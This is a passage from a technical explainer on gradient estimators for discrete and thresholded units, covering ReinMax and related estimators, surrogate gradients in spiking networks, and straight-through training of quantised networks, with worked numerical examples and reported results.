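| REINFORCE | −0.0405 | 0.242 | 0.016 | 0.113 |
| REINFORCE, mean loss subtracted | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Straight-through | −0.144 | 0.176 | −0.08 | 0.128 |
| ReinMax | −0.09 | 0.44 | 0.016 | 0.212 |

ReinMax gives the right gradient on average, but its estimates are the noisiest. With one draw, the straight-through estimator has a lower root mean squared error (0.16, against 0.21 for ReinMax), even though its average has the wrong sign. With about four or more draws, ReinMax is more accurate, because averaging reduces its noise but not the straight-through estimator's bias. REINFORCE with a baseline is the most accurate here, but its noise grows with the number of units. If the loss is a sum of such terms, ReinMax is less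 noisy than REINFORCE once there are more than about 175 units.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. When they minimized the loss in the example, averaged over 128 units, ReinMax came close to the best possible value, while the straight-through estimator did poorly. They also trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few discrete codes and reconstruct it. Over six sizes, the average training loss was 116.7 for the straight-through estimator, 105.2 for its Gumbel-Softmax version and 103.2 for ReinMax, with no measurable difference in running time. On a parsing task, though, test accuracy was 66.3% with the straight-through estimator and 68.1% with ReinMax, so a much better gradient estimate does not always improve the result much.

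### The cost of rare outcomes

ReinMax divides by 2P(h), which makes the derivative 50 times larger than in the straight-through estimator for a 1-in-100 outcome and about half as large for a 99-in-100 outcome. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the final weight on f′(h) from exceeding ½, but the weight now depends heavily on which output the unit sampled.

When the loss is linear, ReinMax can add noise without removing any bias, because the straight-through estimate is already unbiased. Suppose f′ is 1 everywhere and p = 0.01. The straight-through estimate is 0.0099 on every draw, which is exactly the true slope. ReinMax gives 0.495 in 1% of draws and 0.005 in the rest. The average is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.049, about five times the slope.

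It also can't correct every bias. For the loss h − sin(2πh) from the previous section, the derivative is about −5.3 at both h = 0 and h = 1. Averaging the two derivatives still gives −5.3, but the true slope in p is +1.

### Which rules are possible?

In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) set out to describe every sensible estimator of this kind and then find the best ones. They require that the estimate for a sum of two losses be the sum of the separate estimates, and that the estimate be unbiased for every linear loss. They show that the straight-through estimator, ReinMax, an older estimator called DARN and a variant called FouST all meet both requirements. The Gumbel-Softmax version at τ = 1 does not, because it is biased for linear losses, as the value of 1/6 above shows.

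For an on/off unit, such a rule multiplies f′(h) by one weight when the unit is on and another when it is off. If the rule only has to be exact for linear losses, one of the two weights can be chosen freely. The straight-through estimator uses p(1 − p) for both. If the rule must also be exact for h², the on weight has to be (1 − p)/2, because the derivative of h² is zero when the unit is off. The linear condition then sets the off weight to p/2. These are ReinMax's weights, so ReinMax is the only rule of this form that is exact for quadratics.

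For an on/off unit, no weight on the derivative at the sample gives the correct gradient for both h² and h³. The two functions have the same values at 0 and at 1, so the true slope of the expected loss is the same for both, but their derivatives at h = 1 are 2 and 3, and at h = 0 both are zero. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, prove the general result using a loss that has a smooth bump at one possible outcome and whose derivative is zero at every possible outcome. Every rule based on the derivative at the sample then returns zero, although changing the probability of the outcome with the bump changes the expected loss.

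Hooper and Shekhovtsov also prove that ReinMax is the same estimator as ZGR, which Shekhovtsov had published in *Cold Analysis of Rao-Blackwellized Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2023), the same year as ReinMax. ZGR is the zero-temperature limit of the Gumbel-Rao estimator, which reduces the noise of straight-through Gumbel-Softmax by averaging over all the Gumbel noise that would have led to the same output. The averaging removes the rare, enormous gradients, so the variance stays finite.

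ZGR is also the average of the straight-through and DARN estimators, so its match with ReinMax is easy to check for an on/off unit. The straight-through weight is p(1 − p) and the DARN weight is (h − p)². Their average is ½[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)/2 when the unit is on, and p/2 when it is off. The formula for such units predates both 2023 methods, and *MuProp* had already listed it as the "1/2 estimator", from a 2014 paper on DARN.

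When there are more than two outcomes, several rules can be exact for quadratics. Hooper and Shekhovtsov derive the one that minimizes a proxy for variance that does not depend on the loss, and call it the hard minimum-variance estimator. A soft version has some bias on quadratics but less noise, and a setting moves it between the straight-through estimator and the hard version. For an on/off unit, the hard version is ReinMax, and the soft one is a blend of ReinMax and straight-through. In the example, an equal blend averages −0.032, and the sign is right only when ReinMax makes up more than five-sixths of the blend.

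Hooper and Shekhovtsov report that their estimators are competitive with or better than every existing estimator in their tests. According to He and Wu, the minimum-variance estimator does not consistently beat ReinMax in practice, despite its lower theoretical variance.

### Reducing the noise

To find the source of ReinMax's noise, Wang and Bui rewrote the estimator as twice a straight-through estimate, computed with probabilities shifted halfway towards the sampled outcome, minus half an ordinary straight-through estimate. The shift depends on the sample, so the first term changes from draw to draw even when the derivative doesn't. In a small variational autoencoder, the standard deviation was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for the straight-through estimator. Shifting towards the most likely outcome instead of the sampled one reduced ReinMax's standard deviation to 2.87, which confirmed that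 the sample-dependent shift was the source of the noise. However, this change made the bias too large for training.

Wang and Bui proposed two ways to reduce ReinMax's variance. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy part of ReinMax with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy part and uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax as a control variate for it. In theory this leaves the estimate's average unchanged, but Wang and Bui followed the usual Gumbel-Rao code, which ignores one of the derivatives, so their version has slightly more bias than ReinMax.

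At least one of the two estimators had a lower training loss than ReinMax for five of the six autoencoder sizes. The largest improvement, from 101.09 to 100.24, was in a model with eight variables of 64 options each. Switching from straight-through to ReinMax had already lowered the loss by at least 11 for every size, so reducing the remaining noise seems to matter much less than ReinMax's correction did. The sampling inside Gumbel-Rao also makes these estimators about three times slower.

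He and Wu's method, Fini, works for units that output counts as well as those that output categories. The user chooses a degree D, and Fini finds the lowest-variance weight on f′ that is exact for all polynomials up to that degree. For a count Z from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the degree-2 weight for the slope with respect to log λ is (Z + λ)/2. Applying ReinMax to the same count means treating every possible value as a separate category, which adds λ²/2 to the variance of the weight. At λ = 4, the variance rises from 1 to 9.

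Autoencoders with Poisson units, trained on handwritten digits, reached a training loss of 118.9 with Fini-2, 118.6 with Fini-3 and 125.9 with ReinMax. Fini-2 also took about a third less time than ReinMax. A higher degree was not always better. Fini-2 did better than Fini-3 in some of the smaller models, and the variance of the degree-4 weight grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

### What an unbiased estimate needs in a large network

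Sornwanee (2026) points out in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* that computing the exact gradient for d on/off units generally takes 2^d evaluations of the loss. Finite differences still take a number proportional to d. Like REINFORCE, Sornwanee's estimator is unbiased with a single evaluation, but it multiplies the loss by one random factor per unit. Each factor averages 1 but varies, so the noise compounds as units are added. If the square of each factor averaged 1.1, the square of the product over 100 units would average more than 10,000.

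Most practical unbiased methods therefore use extra computation to reduce variance. Some train a separate network to predict the loss from the input, MuProp adds a second forward pass, and others evaluate the loss at two or three samples per step. In a large language model, each additional evaluation requires rerunning all the layers after the sampling units. Shekhovtsov (2021), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, calls unbiased estimators impractical in deep networks and gives this as a reason straight-through is popular.

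Even with the extra evaluations, unbiased methods often train less well than biased ones. Liu and colleagues compared ReinMax with RODEO, one of the strongest unbiased methods, allowing each three evaluations per step. The training loss was 97.8 for ReinMax and 100.5 for RODEO on handwritten digits, and 107.5 and 115.0 on characters from many alphabets. RODEO and REINFORCE did better on simpler problems, with fewer units or larger batches. This is consistent with the example, because an unbiased method gets only one number from each run, the loss, while backpropagation gives a separate derivative for every unit.

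Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, train networks with low-precision weights by combining the straight-through gradient with estimates that use only loss values. These estimates are unbiased but take a lot of computation. Combining the two reduces the straight-through estimator's bias.

Using the derivative adds computation when the switches are meant to skip work. If a switch multiplies the output of some part of the network, the derivative with respect to the switch depends on that output even when the switch is off, so the program has to run the part it was meant to skip. Liu and colleagues note that ReinMax requires the whole network to be active for this reason, and they developed a separate method for models that send each input to only a few of their components. REINFORCE does not require this, because it needs only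 the loss that the sampled network produced.

All these corrections also require knowing the probability of each output. A deterministic threshold has no such probability, so REINFORCE and ReinMax don't apply to it unless the designer adds noise.

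## How do surrogate gradients work, and how much does their shape matter?

A surrogate gradient keeps the hard threshold in the forward pass but replaces its derivative in the backward pass with a bump centred on the threshold. Inputs near the threshold get the most weight, whereas the deterministic straight-through rule weights all inputs equally. Networks usually train about equally well with bumps of quite different shapes. The bump's height matters more, because the backward pass can multiply by it at every layer and time step.

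Most research on surrogate gradients concerns spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses called spikes, as brain cells do. Each spike is the output of a step function.

### A unit with a voltage

Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, use a common model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has an input current I, which rises or falls with each incoming spike and then fades, and a voltage U, which plays the role of the pre-activation. At each time step n:

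1. The voltage moves part of the way towards the current, to λU[n] + (1 − λ)I[n], where λ is slightly below 1.
2. If the voltage has passed the threshold of 1, the unit fires. Its output S[n] = H(U[n] − 1) is then 1, and otherwise 0.
3. After a spike, the voltage resets to 0.

Together these steps give

U[n+1] = (λU[n] + (1 − λ)I[n]) · (1 − S[n]).

Zenke and Vogels let the voltage decay with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so λ is about 0.905 for a time step of 1 millisecond. With a constant current of 2, the voltage rises from 0 to 1.007 in seven steps. The unit fires, and the voltage returns to 0 at the next step.

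Training uses backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as another layer with the same weights and runs the backward pass from the last step to the first. The derivative of the step function appears wherever a spike affects the next layer, connected units in the same layer, or the unit's own reset.

A surrogate replaces that derivative with a function h(x) of the distance x = U − 1 from the threshold. Zenke and Vogels compared three, each with a slope parameter k that makes the bump narrower as it increases:

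- the derivative of a "fast sigmoid", h(x) = 1/(1 + k|x|)²
- the derivative of an ordinary sigmoid s, h(x) = s(kx) · (1 − s(kx)), which people also use to train on/off masks
- a triangle, h(x) = max(0, 1 − k|x|)

At k = 10 their values are:

| Distance from threshold | Fast sigmoid | Sigmoid | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
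| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0 |

### How the scale compounds

If the backward pass multiplies the gradient by 0.5 at each of ten layers or time steps, about 0.1% of it remains. With a factor of 1.5, the gradient grows 58-fold. The weights also contribute factors, so they can partly offset a surrogate that is too small or too large, but even a small error in scale compounds over many steps.

The reset makes this worse. Differentiating the voltage equation, as Gygax and Zenke (2024) do in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, shows that one time step multiplies the gradient by

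λ(1 − S) − h · (λU + (1 − λ)I).

Suppose the current is 1 and the voltage is just below the threshold, so that the last bracket is about 1. With a surrogate of height 1, the factor is 0.905 − 1, or about −0.1. With a height of 10, it is about −9.1, and three such steps multiply the gradient by about −750. Many programs avoid this by detaching the reset, which makes the factor 0.905 whatever the surrogate's height.

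### Harmless shapes and harmful scales

Zenke and Vogels tested these choices on an artificial task with ten classes. In each example, 20 input neurons fired once each within about 50 milliseconds, and the classes differed only in spike timing. The network needed a hidden layer to solve the task. For each surrogate, they tried many combinations of slope and learning rate, then compared the surrogates by their best results.

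The fast sigmoid gave high accuracy over a wide range of slopes. The sigmoid and the triangle worked over narrower ranges, but their best accuracy was about the same. A constant surrogate, h = 1, which is the deterministic straight-through rule, did no better than a network without a hidden layer. The surrogate therefore had to weight inputs by their distance from the threshold here, but the exact weighting was not essential.

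To test whether the surrogate's scale matters, they multiplied the fast-sigmoid surrogate by k, which raised its peak from 1 to k. This did not reduce accuracy when the reset was detached and there were no connections within the layer. In a network with one hidden layer, each path back from the loss then crosses the surrogate only once, so the scaling multiplies the hidden layer's whole gradient by k. Their optimiser, Adam, cancels this factor because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. When the gradient also flowed through the reset, accuracy fell, and it fell further in deeper networks. When the gradient flowed through connections within the layer, accuracy dropped to chance even with one hidden layer.

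They also trained networks on more realistic data, using the fast sigmoid with k = 10. The networks reached 98.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness converted to a spike time, and 85.3% on recordings of 35 spoken words.

### Where shape makes a difference

Surrogate-trained networks have since become much larger. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) cites one with 65 million parameters that reaches 85.65% on ImageNet. Newer experiments mostly show that the surrogate's shape has a small effect in supervised learning, with some exceptions.

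*A2SG* (Kang, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses a lopsided surrogate that gives more weight to units with higher voltages and whose width adjusts during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this surrogate reached 95.29% accuracy, compared with 94.84% for a fixed box-shaped surrogate and 94.98% for a box with adjustable width. The gap was larger on the 100-class version. With adjustable widths, one network scored 78.6% with a box and 80.5% with a triangle.

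The height had a much larger effect. The surrogate is a sloping line across the window, and raising the line's midpoint from 0.6 to 3 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.3% to 88.0%. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced accuracy to 20.3%, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of height, because the line then runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and the surrogate has the wrong sign in 40% of the window.

Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a spiking controller for a small drone. The slope of the surrogate barely mattered when the controller learned by imitating recorded flights. But when it learned by trial and error, broad surrogates, or ones that narrowed on a schedule, improved performance by a factor of 2.1. They attribute the improvement to noise in the gradient, which makes the controller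 try more varied actions. But broad surrogates also send larger gradients to the early layers, which could account for part of the improvement.

They also found that in the layers furthest from the output, the gradient from a broad surrogate (k = 1) had almost no directional agreement with the gradient from a narrow one (k = 100). They used the narrow surrogate as a stand-in for the true gradient, but it is still a surrogate, so the comparison doesn't show how wrong either gradient is. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) reports that very steep (narrow) surrogates can make the gradient explode, while very shallow ones make learning slow.

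*Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (Kook, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes another scale problem, which arises when the thresholds are learned as well as the weights. A surrogate shaped like a box of width 1 and centred on the threshold covers most voltages if the threshold falls to 0.1, including many that are far from the threshold relative to the threshold's size, but may cover almost none if the threshold rises to 5. Making the width proportional to the threshold fixes the coverage, but the chain rule then divides the gradient by the threshold, which multiplies it by 10 when the threshold is 0.1 and by 0.2 when it is 5. Kook and colleagues cancel this factor by multiplying each spike by the threshold during training, then absorb the multiplication into the next layer's weights afterwards.

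### Surrogates as noisy units

Gygax and Zenke give surrogates a theoretical basis by adding noise to the units. If a unit fires with a probability that is a sigmoid of its voltage, and the surrogate is the derivative of that sigmoid, the backward pass is Hinton's version of the straight-through estimator. For a single unit, this estimator gives the exact derivative of the average output.

In a network with several layers, the matching surrogate gives the same gradient as the smoothed method of Arya and colleagues. It therefore has the same bias, but the theory still shows that the surrogate should be the derivative of the firing probability.

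Most spiking networks have no noise, and the argument is weaker for them. As the noise shrinks to zero, the sigmoid steepens into a step, and the matching surrogate becomes zero everywhere except at the threshold. In practice, people use a much broader surrogate.

Gygax and Zenke show that this mismatch can reverse the gradient's sign. In their example, a unit g feeds two others through weights of 0.05 and 0.1. The first unit raises the output and the second lowers it equally strongly. All the units are sigmoids with a slope of 100, so the true gradient exists. At g = 0.5 the second unit is at 0.993, so near its maximum that it barely responds to g. If we leave out the factors both paths share, raising g has an effect of 0.05 × 0.070 = 0.0035 through the first unit and −0.1 × 0.0066 = −0.0007 through the second, so the output rises. A surrogate with a slope of 25 overstates how much both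 units respond, especially the second. The effects become 0.05 × 0.227 = 0.011 and −0.1 × 0.173 = −0.017, so their sum is negative and the surrogate gradient has the wrong sign.

### Is there a loss that surrogate gradients descend?

When the forward pass uses a hard threshold, surrogate training is generally not gradient descent on any loss. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* describes it as gradient descent on a "virtual surrogate loss", but that description would be right if the forward pass also used the smooth function.

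To see why, take an output y = w · H(a) and a triangular surrogate 1 − |a|. The surrogate slope is w(1 − |a|) in the direction of a, and H(a) in the direction of w. Now change the two parameters in a loop, keeping a just above 0 or higher throughout, and add up the slopes along the way:

1. Raise a from 0 to 1 with w = 0. The total is 0.
2. Raise w from 0 to 1 with a = 1. This adds 1.
3. Lower a from 1 to 0 with w = 1. This subtracts 0.5, the area under the surrogate.
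4. Lower w from 1 to 0. This subtracts 1.

The parameters are back where they started, but the total is −0.5. If the surrogate were the gradient of some function, the total would be 0, because the function would have the same value at the start and the end. Gygax and Zenke ran this test numerically on their small network, following a circle through its parameters. The true slopes added up to zero, but the surrogate slopes did not, however finely they divided the circle. Surrogate descent is therefore not guaranteed to reach a local minimum, even if it usually lowers the loss.

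The theory is better for noisy networks, but they did not perform much better in practice. On spoken digits, a noisy network reached a test accuracy of 85.1% and a deterministic one 84.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. The noisy network did equally well when Gygax and Zenke switched its noise off after training, but the deterministic network did poorly when they added noise.

### Exact gradients and missing spikes

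Spiking networks can also be trained without a surrogate, because the time of a spike usually changes smoothly with the weights. If the voltage is rising by 0.1 per millisecond when it reaches the threshold, raising the voltage by 0.01 makes the unit fire 0.1 milliseconds earlier. *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) introduced EventProp, which uses this relationship to calculate the exact gradient of the loss, passing errors backwards only at the times of spikes.

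This gradient accounts for spikes that shift in time, but not for spikes that appear or vanish. If the voltage is rising by only 0.001 per millisecond at the threshold, the same calculation gives a shift of 10 milliseconds, and the shift grows without limit as the crossing becomes shallower. If the voltage peaks just below the threshold, there is no spike and so no gradient from it. The loss can jump when the spike vanishes, and the exact gradient leaves out that jump, so it can be biased for the same reason as in the flagging example.

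Nowotny, Turner and Knight (2022), in *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks*, found a case in which this stopped a network from learning. EventProp reached a test accuracy of 97.8% on handwritten digits, but on spoken digits with 20 classes, a similar network reached only 10.9% on its training data, where guessing would give 5%. Their loss penalised wrong answers at every moment, including the silence before and after each word. The updates reduced the input to the hidden neurons that supported the correct answer until those neurons stopped firing. The gradient did not include the effect of losing their spikes on the loss.

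Cutting each recording to its first 400 milliseconds, which removed the silence at the end, raised training accuracy to 30.2%. It worked better to sum the output voltages over the whole recording, with more weight on earlier times, and score only the total. The best network combined this loss with random variations of the training data and delayed copies of the input, and reached a test accuracy of 93.5%.

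### Rounded weights

In networks with rounded weights, the choice of surrogate can matter even less. To save memory, such a network stores each weight as one of a few allowed values. During training, the program keeps a precise weight w, rounds it for the forward pass and updates w in the backward pass. Rounding is a staircase of step functions, so it needs a substitute derivative d(w). Researchers have proposed many. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues list 15 in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) and prove that a large class of such derivatives trains a network in almost the same way as the straight-through choice, d = 1.

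The proof relies on the loss depending only on the rounded weights. Two networks with the same rounded weights get the same loss gradient g, so their rounded weights keep matching as long as their weights cross the rounding boundaries at the same times. With a learning rate of η, a custom estimator moves w by −ηg · d(w). The weight's position can also be measured on a stretched scale M(w) with slope α/d(w), where the constant α keeps the distance between boundaries unchanged. On that scale, the same step is approximately −αηg, which is a straight-through step with a learning rate of αη.

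For example, let the boundaries be 0 and 1, and let d be 0.5 in the lower half of the interval and 2 in the upper half. (The theorem requires d to vary smoothly, but a jump keeps the arithmetic simple.) Then α = 1/(0.5/0.5 + 0.5/2) = 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 has a stretched position of 0.8. If g = −1 and η = 0.01, the custom weight rises by 0.02 per step and reaches the upper boundary in 25 steps. The straight-through weight starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.008 per step, so it also takes 25 steps. If g = 1, both reach the lower boundary after 100 steps.

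With plain gradient descent, the match therefore requires adjusting both the initial weights and the learning rate. Adam needs neither adjustment, because dividing by recent gradient sizes largely cancels a slowly changing factor such as d(w). The theorem assumes that d stays above some positive constant, varies smoothly, and has the same shape between each pair of neighbouring boundaries. The learning rate must also be small, because each step adds a mismatch proportional to the square of the learning rate. Estimators that are zero outside a window break the first assumption, and Schoenbauer and colleagues treat them separately.

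The experiments support the theorem more clearly for small networks than for large ones. In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits with plain gradient descent, 98.3% of the rounded weights were the same at the end of training whether the network used straight-through or the custom estimator. Raising the learning rate by 1% without changing the estimator gave 98.7% agreement. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the two estimators agreed on 68.9% of the rounded weights, compared with 75.6% for the 1% change in learning rate and 67.5% for the two estimators without the adjustments. Validation accuracy was 69.8% with straight-through and 68.8% with the custom estimator.

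The theorem covers rounded weights but not thresholds on activations, such as those in a spiking network. A weight has one value for the whole batch, so d(w) multiplies its gradient by one positive number and cannot change the gradient's sign. A unit's voltage differs between examples and time steps, so its surrogate changes how much each example and time step contributes to the summed gradient, which can change the sum's sign. This is why a constant surrogate can be harmless for rounded weights and still fail in the hidden layer that Zenke and Vogels trained.

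### Smoothing several layers together

Some methods start with a smooth function in both the forward and backward passes and gradually sharpen it into a step. In *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants*, Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini studied how to coordinate the sharpening across layers. Like Gygax and Zenke, they treat each smooth function as the average output of a step with noise added to its input. For example, uniform noise turns the step into a straight ramp, and logistic noise turns it into a sigmoid.

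The smoothed network provably approaches the hard one for every input if the smoothing disappears faster in layers nearer the input. For example, suppose a first-layer unit should output 1 but outputs 0.99 because of the smoothing, and a second-layer unit should fire when it receives at least 1. If the second unit's ramp rises from 0 to 1 between inputs of 0.9 and 1, it outputs 0.9, which is close to correct. If the ramp has already narrowed to a width of 0.005, it starts at 0.995, so an input of 0.99 gives 0. Sharpening the first layer sooner avoids this, because once the first unit outputs 0.9999, even the narrow ramp gives 0.98.

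The theorem covers only the forward pass, so it doesn't show that the gradients point in a useful direction. Spallanzani and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network in which nearly all weights and activations could take only three values. The shape of the noise had at most a minor effect on accuracy, but training did not converge reliably unless they coordinated the smoothing across layers.

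## Why do networks trained with biased gradients still learn?

Gradient descent can tolerate a gradient that is somewhat wrong, because a small enough step lowers the loss as long as it points less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. The straight-through gradient provably meets this condition in certain small networks. For large networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Large networks often learn well, but the bias can show up late in training, when some weights keep flipping between two rounded values.

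### Training with rounded weights

Much of the evidence comes from quantised training, in which the program keeps a precise copy of every weight but uses rounded weights in the forward pass. With the deterministic straight-through rule, the program computes the gradient for the rounded weights and applies that same gradient to the precise copies. Many programs also round the activations, which requires a second substitute derivative.

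The precise copies of the weights let small updates add up. Suppose the allowed values are 0 and 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient is −1. A precise weight of 0.2 reaches 0.5 after 30 steps, and its rounded value switches from 0 to 1. If the program stored only the rounded weight, each step would move it from 0 to 0.01 and rounding would return it to 0. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) points out that with small steps, training would be stuck wherever it started.

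### The angle between the two gradients

A single unit shows why the straight-through gradient can point in a useful direction. Suppose the unit outputs H(w · z), the correct output is H(w* · z), and the loss is half the squared difference. The entries of z are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and w* has length 1. On one example, the straight-through gradient is

(H(w · z) − H(w* · z)) · z.

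Averaging H(w · z) · z over all inputs gives a vector of length 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, in the direction of w, because the components of z perpendicular to w average to zero. The average straight-through gradient is therefore 0.40 times the difference between w (rescaled to length 1) and w*. If w has length 1, a step against this gradient moves it straight towards w*.

If θ is the angle between w and w*, the two outputs disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs, so the expected loss is θ/(2π). Following the true gradient downhill turns w towards w* without changing its length. The angle between the straight-through gradient and the true one is θ/2. If w is 60 degrees off, the straight-through gradient is 30 degrees off, and even if w is 170 degrees off, it is only 85 degrees off.

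Yin and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with two layers. The first layer applies the same weights w to several patches of the input and thresholds each result. The second layer adds up the thresholded values with weights v. The labels come from a network of the same form with weights w* and v*, and training has to recover both. They compare three substitutes for the derivative of the step function:

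- the identity rule, which is always 1
- the ReLU rule, which is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones
- the clipped ReLU rule, which is 1 only for pre-activations between 0 and 1.

Two gradients form an acute angle if their inner product is positive. For the identity rule, the inner product of the average straight-through gradient and the true gradient for w is

(v · v*)² · sin θ / ((2π)^1.5 · |w|).

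For the ReLU rule it is half as large, and for the clipped ReLU rule it is another positive multiple of (v · v*)². All three rules therefore give a gradient at an acute angle to the true one unless v · v* is zero, in which case the true gradient for w is also zero. The second layer's gradient is exact because no threshold lies between v and the loss.

*Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) extends the analysis to activations with more than two levels and to classification problems that a linear boundary cannot solve.

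### Where the identity rule becomes unstable

A substitute gradient at an acute angle to the true gradient can still raise the loss if it stays large near a minimum. A step lowers the loss in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, but the curvature of the loss adds an increase proportional to the square of the step's length. The true gradient shrinks to zero near a smooth minimum, and the decrease shrinks with it. If the substitute gradient does not shrink too, the increase eventually exceeds the decrease.

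Yin and colleagues prove that the ReLU and clipped ReLU rules avoid this problem in their two-layer network. If the learning rate is small enough and w does not shrink towards zero, the expected loss never rises and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point. The identity rule has no such guarantee. With two patches and v* = (1, 0), for example, the expected loss has a poor local minimum where v = (−1/3, 2/3) and w points exactly away from w*. The ReLU rule's average gradient is zero there, but the identity rule's has length 0.09, so training with the identity rule cannot settle at that point.

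Failing to settle in a poor minimum may not matter much, and at the correct weights the identity rule's average gradient is zero as well. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the rule would abandon a good solution. The experiments with deeper networks do. Yin and colleagues left the weights precise, rounded the activations, and measured these validation accuracies:

| Network and task | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
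| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 2 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

They then continued training the two better 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions with the identity rule at a learning rate of only 0.00001. The training loss and validation error rose substantially within 20 epochs (passes through the data). After another 200 epochs at normal learning rates, the network reached a much worse solution.

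The ReLU rule also failed in the 2-bit ResNet-20, although the theorem guarantees descent for it in the two-layer network. Clipped ReLU did better, and one likely reason is that its gradient is zero above the highest quantization level, where the rounded activation is flat. The ReLU rule still passes back a gradient there, even though changing the input within that range doesn't change the output.

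### How much data does it take?

The proofs by Yin and colleagues assume unlimited data. Jeong and colleagues study how many examples training needs when the first layer's n weights are also binary, each either 1/√n or −1/√n. The second layer is fixed and known, the inputs are normally distributed, and the labels may contain random noise. Training uses the ReLU rule for the activations and the identity rule for the weights.

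With N examples, the straight-through gradient is close to a positive multiple of w − w*, the same direction as for the single unit. The error in each coordinate is at most proportional to √(n/N). For a weight with the wrong sign, the part of the gradient that corrects it is proportional to 1/√n. The ratio of the error to this part, ρ, is therefore at most proportional to n/√N, and the correction outweighs the error once N is of order n².

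For example, when ρ = 0.1 and the learning rate is constant, a precise weight that crosses to the wrong sign returns at the next step and then keeps the right sign for at least eight steps. Over a long enough run, the average of each rounded weight has the right sign, so rounding the averages recovers w* exactly.

Getting the correct weights at a single step is harder, because all n signs have to be right at once. This must happen at some step if each sign is wrong less than 1/n of the time, which requires ρ to be about 1/n and N to be of order n⁴, as in the theorem for the last iterate (the current weights, without averaging). The n⁴ may be more than is needed. In simulations without label noise, the required number of examples grew roughly as n² for both the last iterate and the average, although the last iterate needed more.

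Even with that much data, noisy labels can prevent training from settling at the correct weights, w*. The noise in a finite sample does not cancel exactly, so the gradient at w* is not zero. The precise weights keep drifting until one of them crosses zero and its rounded copy flips. Jeong and colleagues prove that training then leaves w* and returns to it infinitely often, with a probability of at least roughly one half over the draw of the data. In a simulation with 25 weights and 140 examples, training left and returned repeatedly. They consider the drift beneficial because it also prevents training from stalling at wrong weights, but someone who stops at an arbitrary step may not end up with the best weights.

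The assumption of normally distributed inputs matters. In the single-unit calculation, everything perpendicular to w cancelled because the inputs were spread evenly in all directions. Inputs between 0 and 1 all lie on one side of zero, so the cancellation fails. Jeong and colleagues found that training on such inputs, or on inputs that were 0 or 1 at random, rarely found the correct weights however many examples they used. Normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, notably improved the success rate. It also helped a small binary network for handwritten digits, which reached a training accuracy of about 30% without normalisation and 96% with it.

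### A plateau, then a sharp drop

In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) analyse how the error changes while training a linear regression with rounded weights and inputs. The data are normally distributed, and each step uses a new example. As the number of weights grows, the randomness averages out and the learning curve approaches the solution of a differential equation. To derive that equation, they also assume that the part of the weight vector unrelated to the correct answer looks like random noise.

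The equation predicts that the error on new data stays nearly flat for a while, drops sharply, and then levels off. Simulations with 900 weights matched this prediction closely. A flat stretch early in training therefore does not prove that the straight-through gradient has failed. The length of the plateau depends on the range of allowed values. With 3-bit weights, a range of −0.25 to 0.25 slowed learning and left a higher final error, while moderate to large ranges made the drop come sooner. Rounding the inputs as well slowed learning and raised the final error, and with 3-bit inputs the error sometimes went up and down before settling.

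Ichikawa and colleagues also calculate the final error for a very small learning rate. If the ideal weight lies a fraction p of the way between two neighboring allowed values that are Δ apart, rounding the weights adds an error proportional to Δ² · p(1 − p). This is the variance of a weight that takes the upper value a fraction p of the time and the lower value otherwise. Rounding the ideal weight to the nearest allowed value would add less error.

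### Weights that flip back and forth

*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) reproduces this behaviour with a single weight. Suppose the ideal weight is 0.7, the allowed values are 0 and 1, and the loss is ½(r − 0.7)², where r is the rounded weight. The loss is 0.245 at r = 0 and 0.045 at r = 1, so the weight should round to 1. The straight-through gradient is r − 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.01, the precise weight moves as follows:

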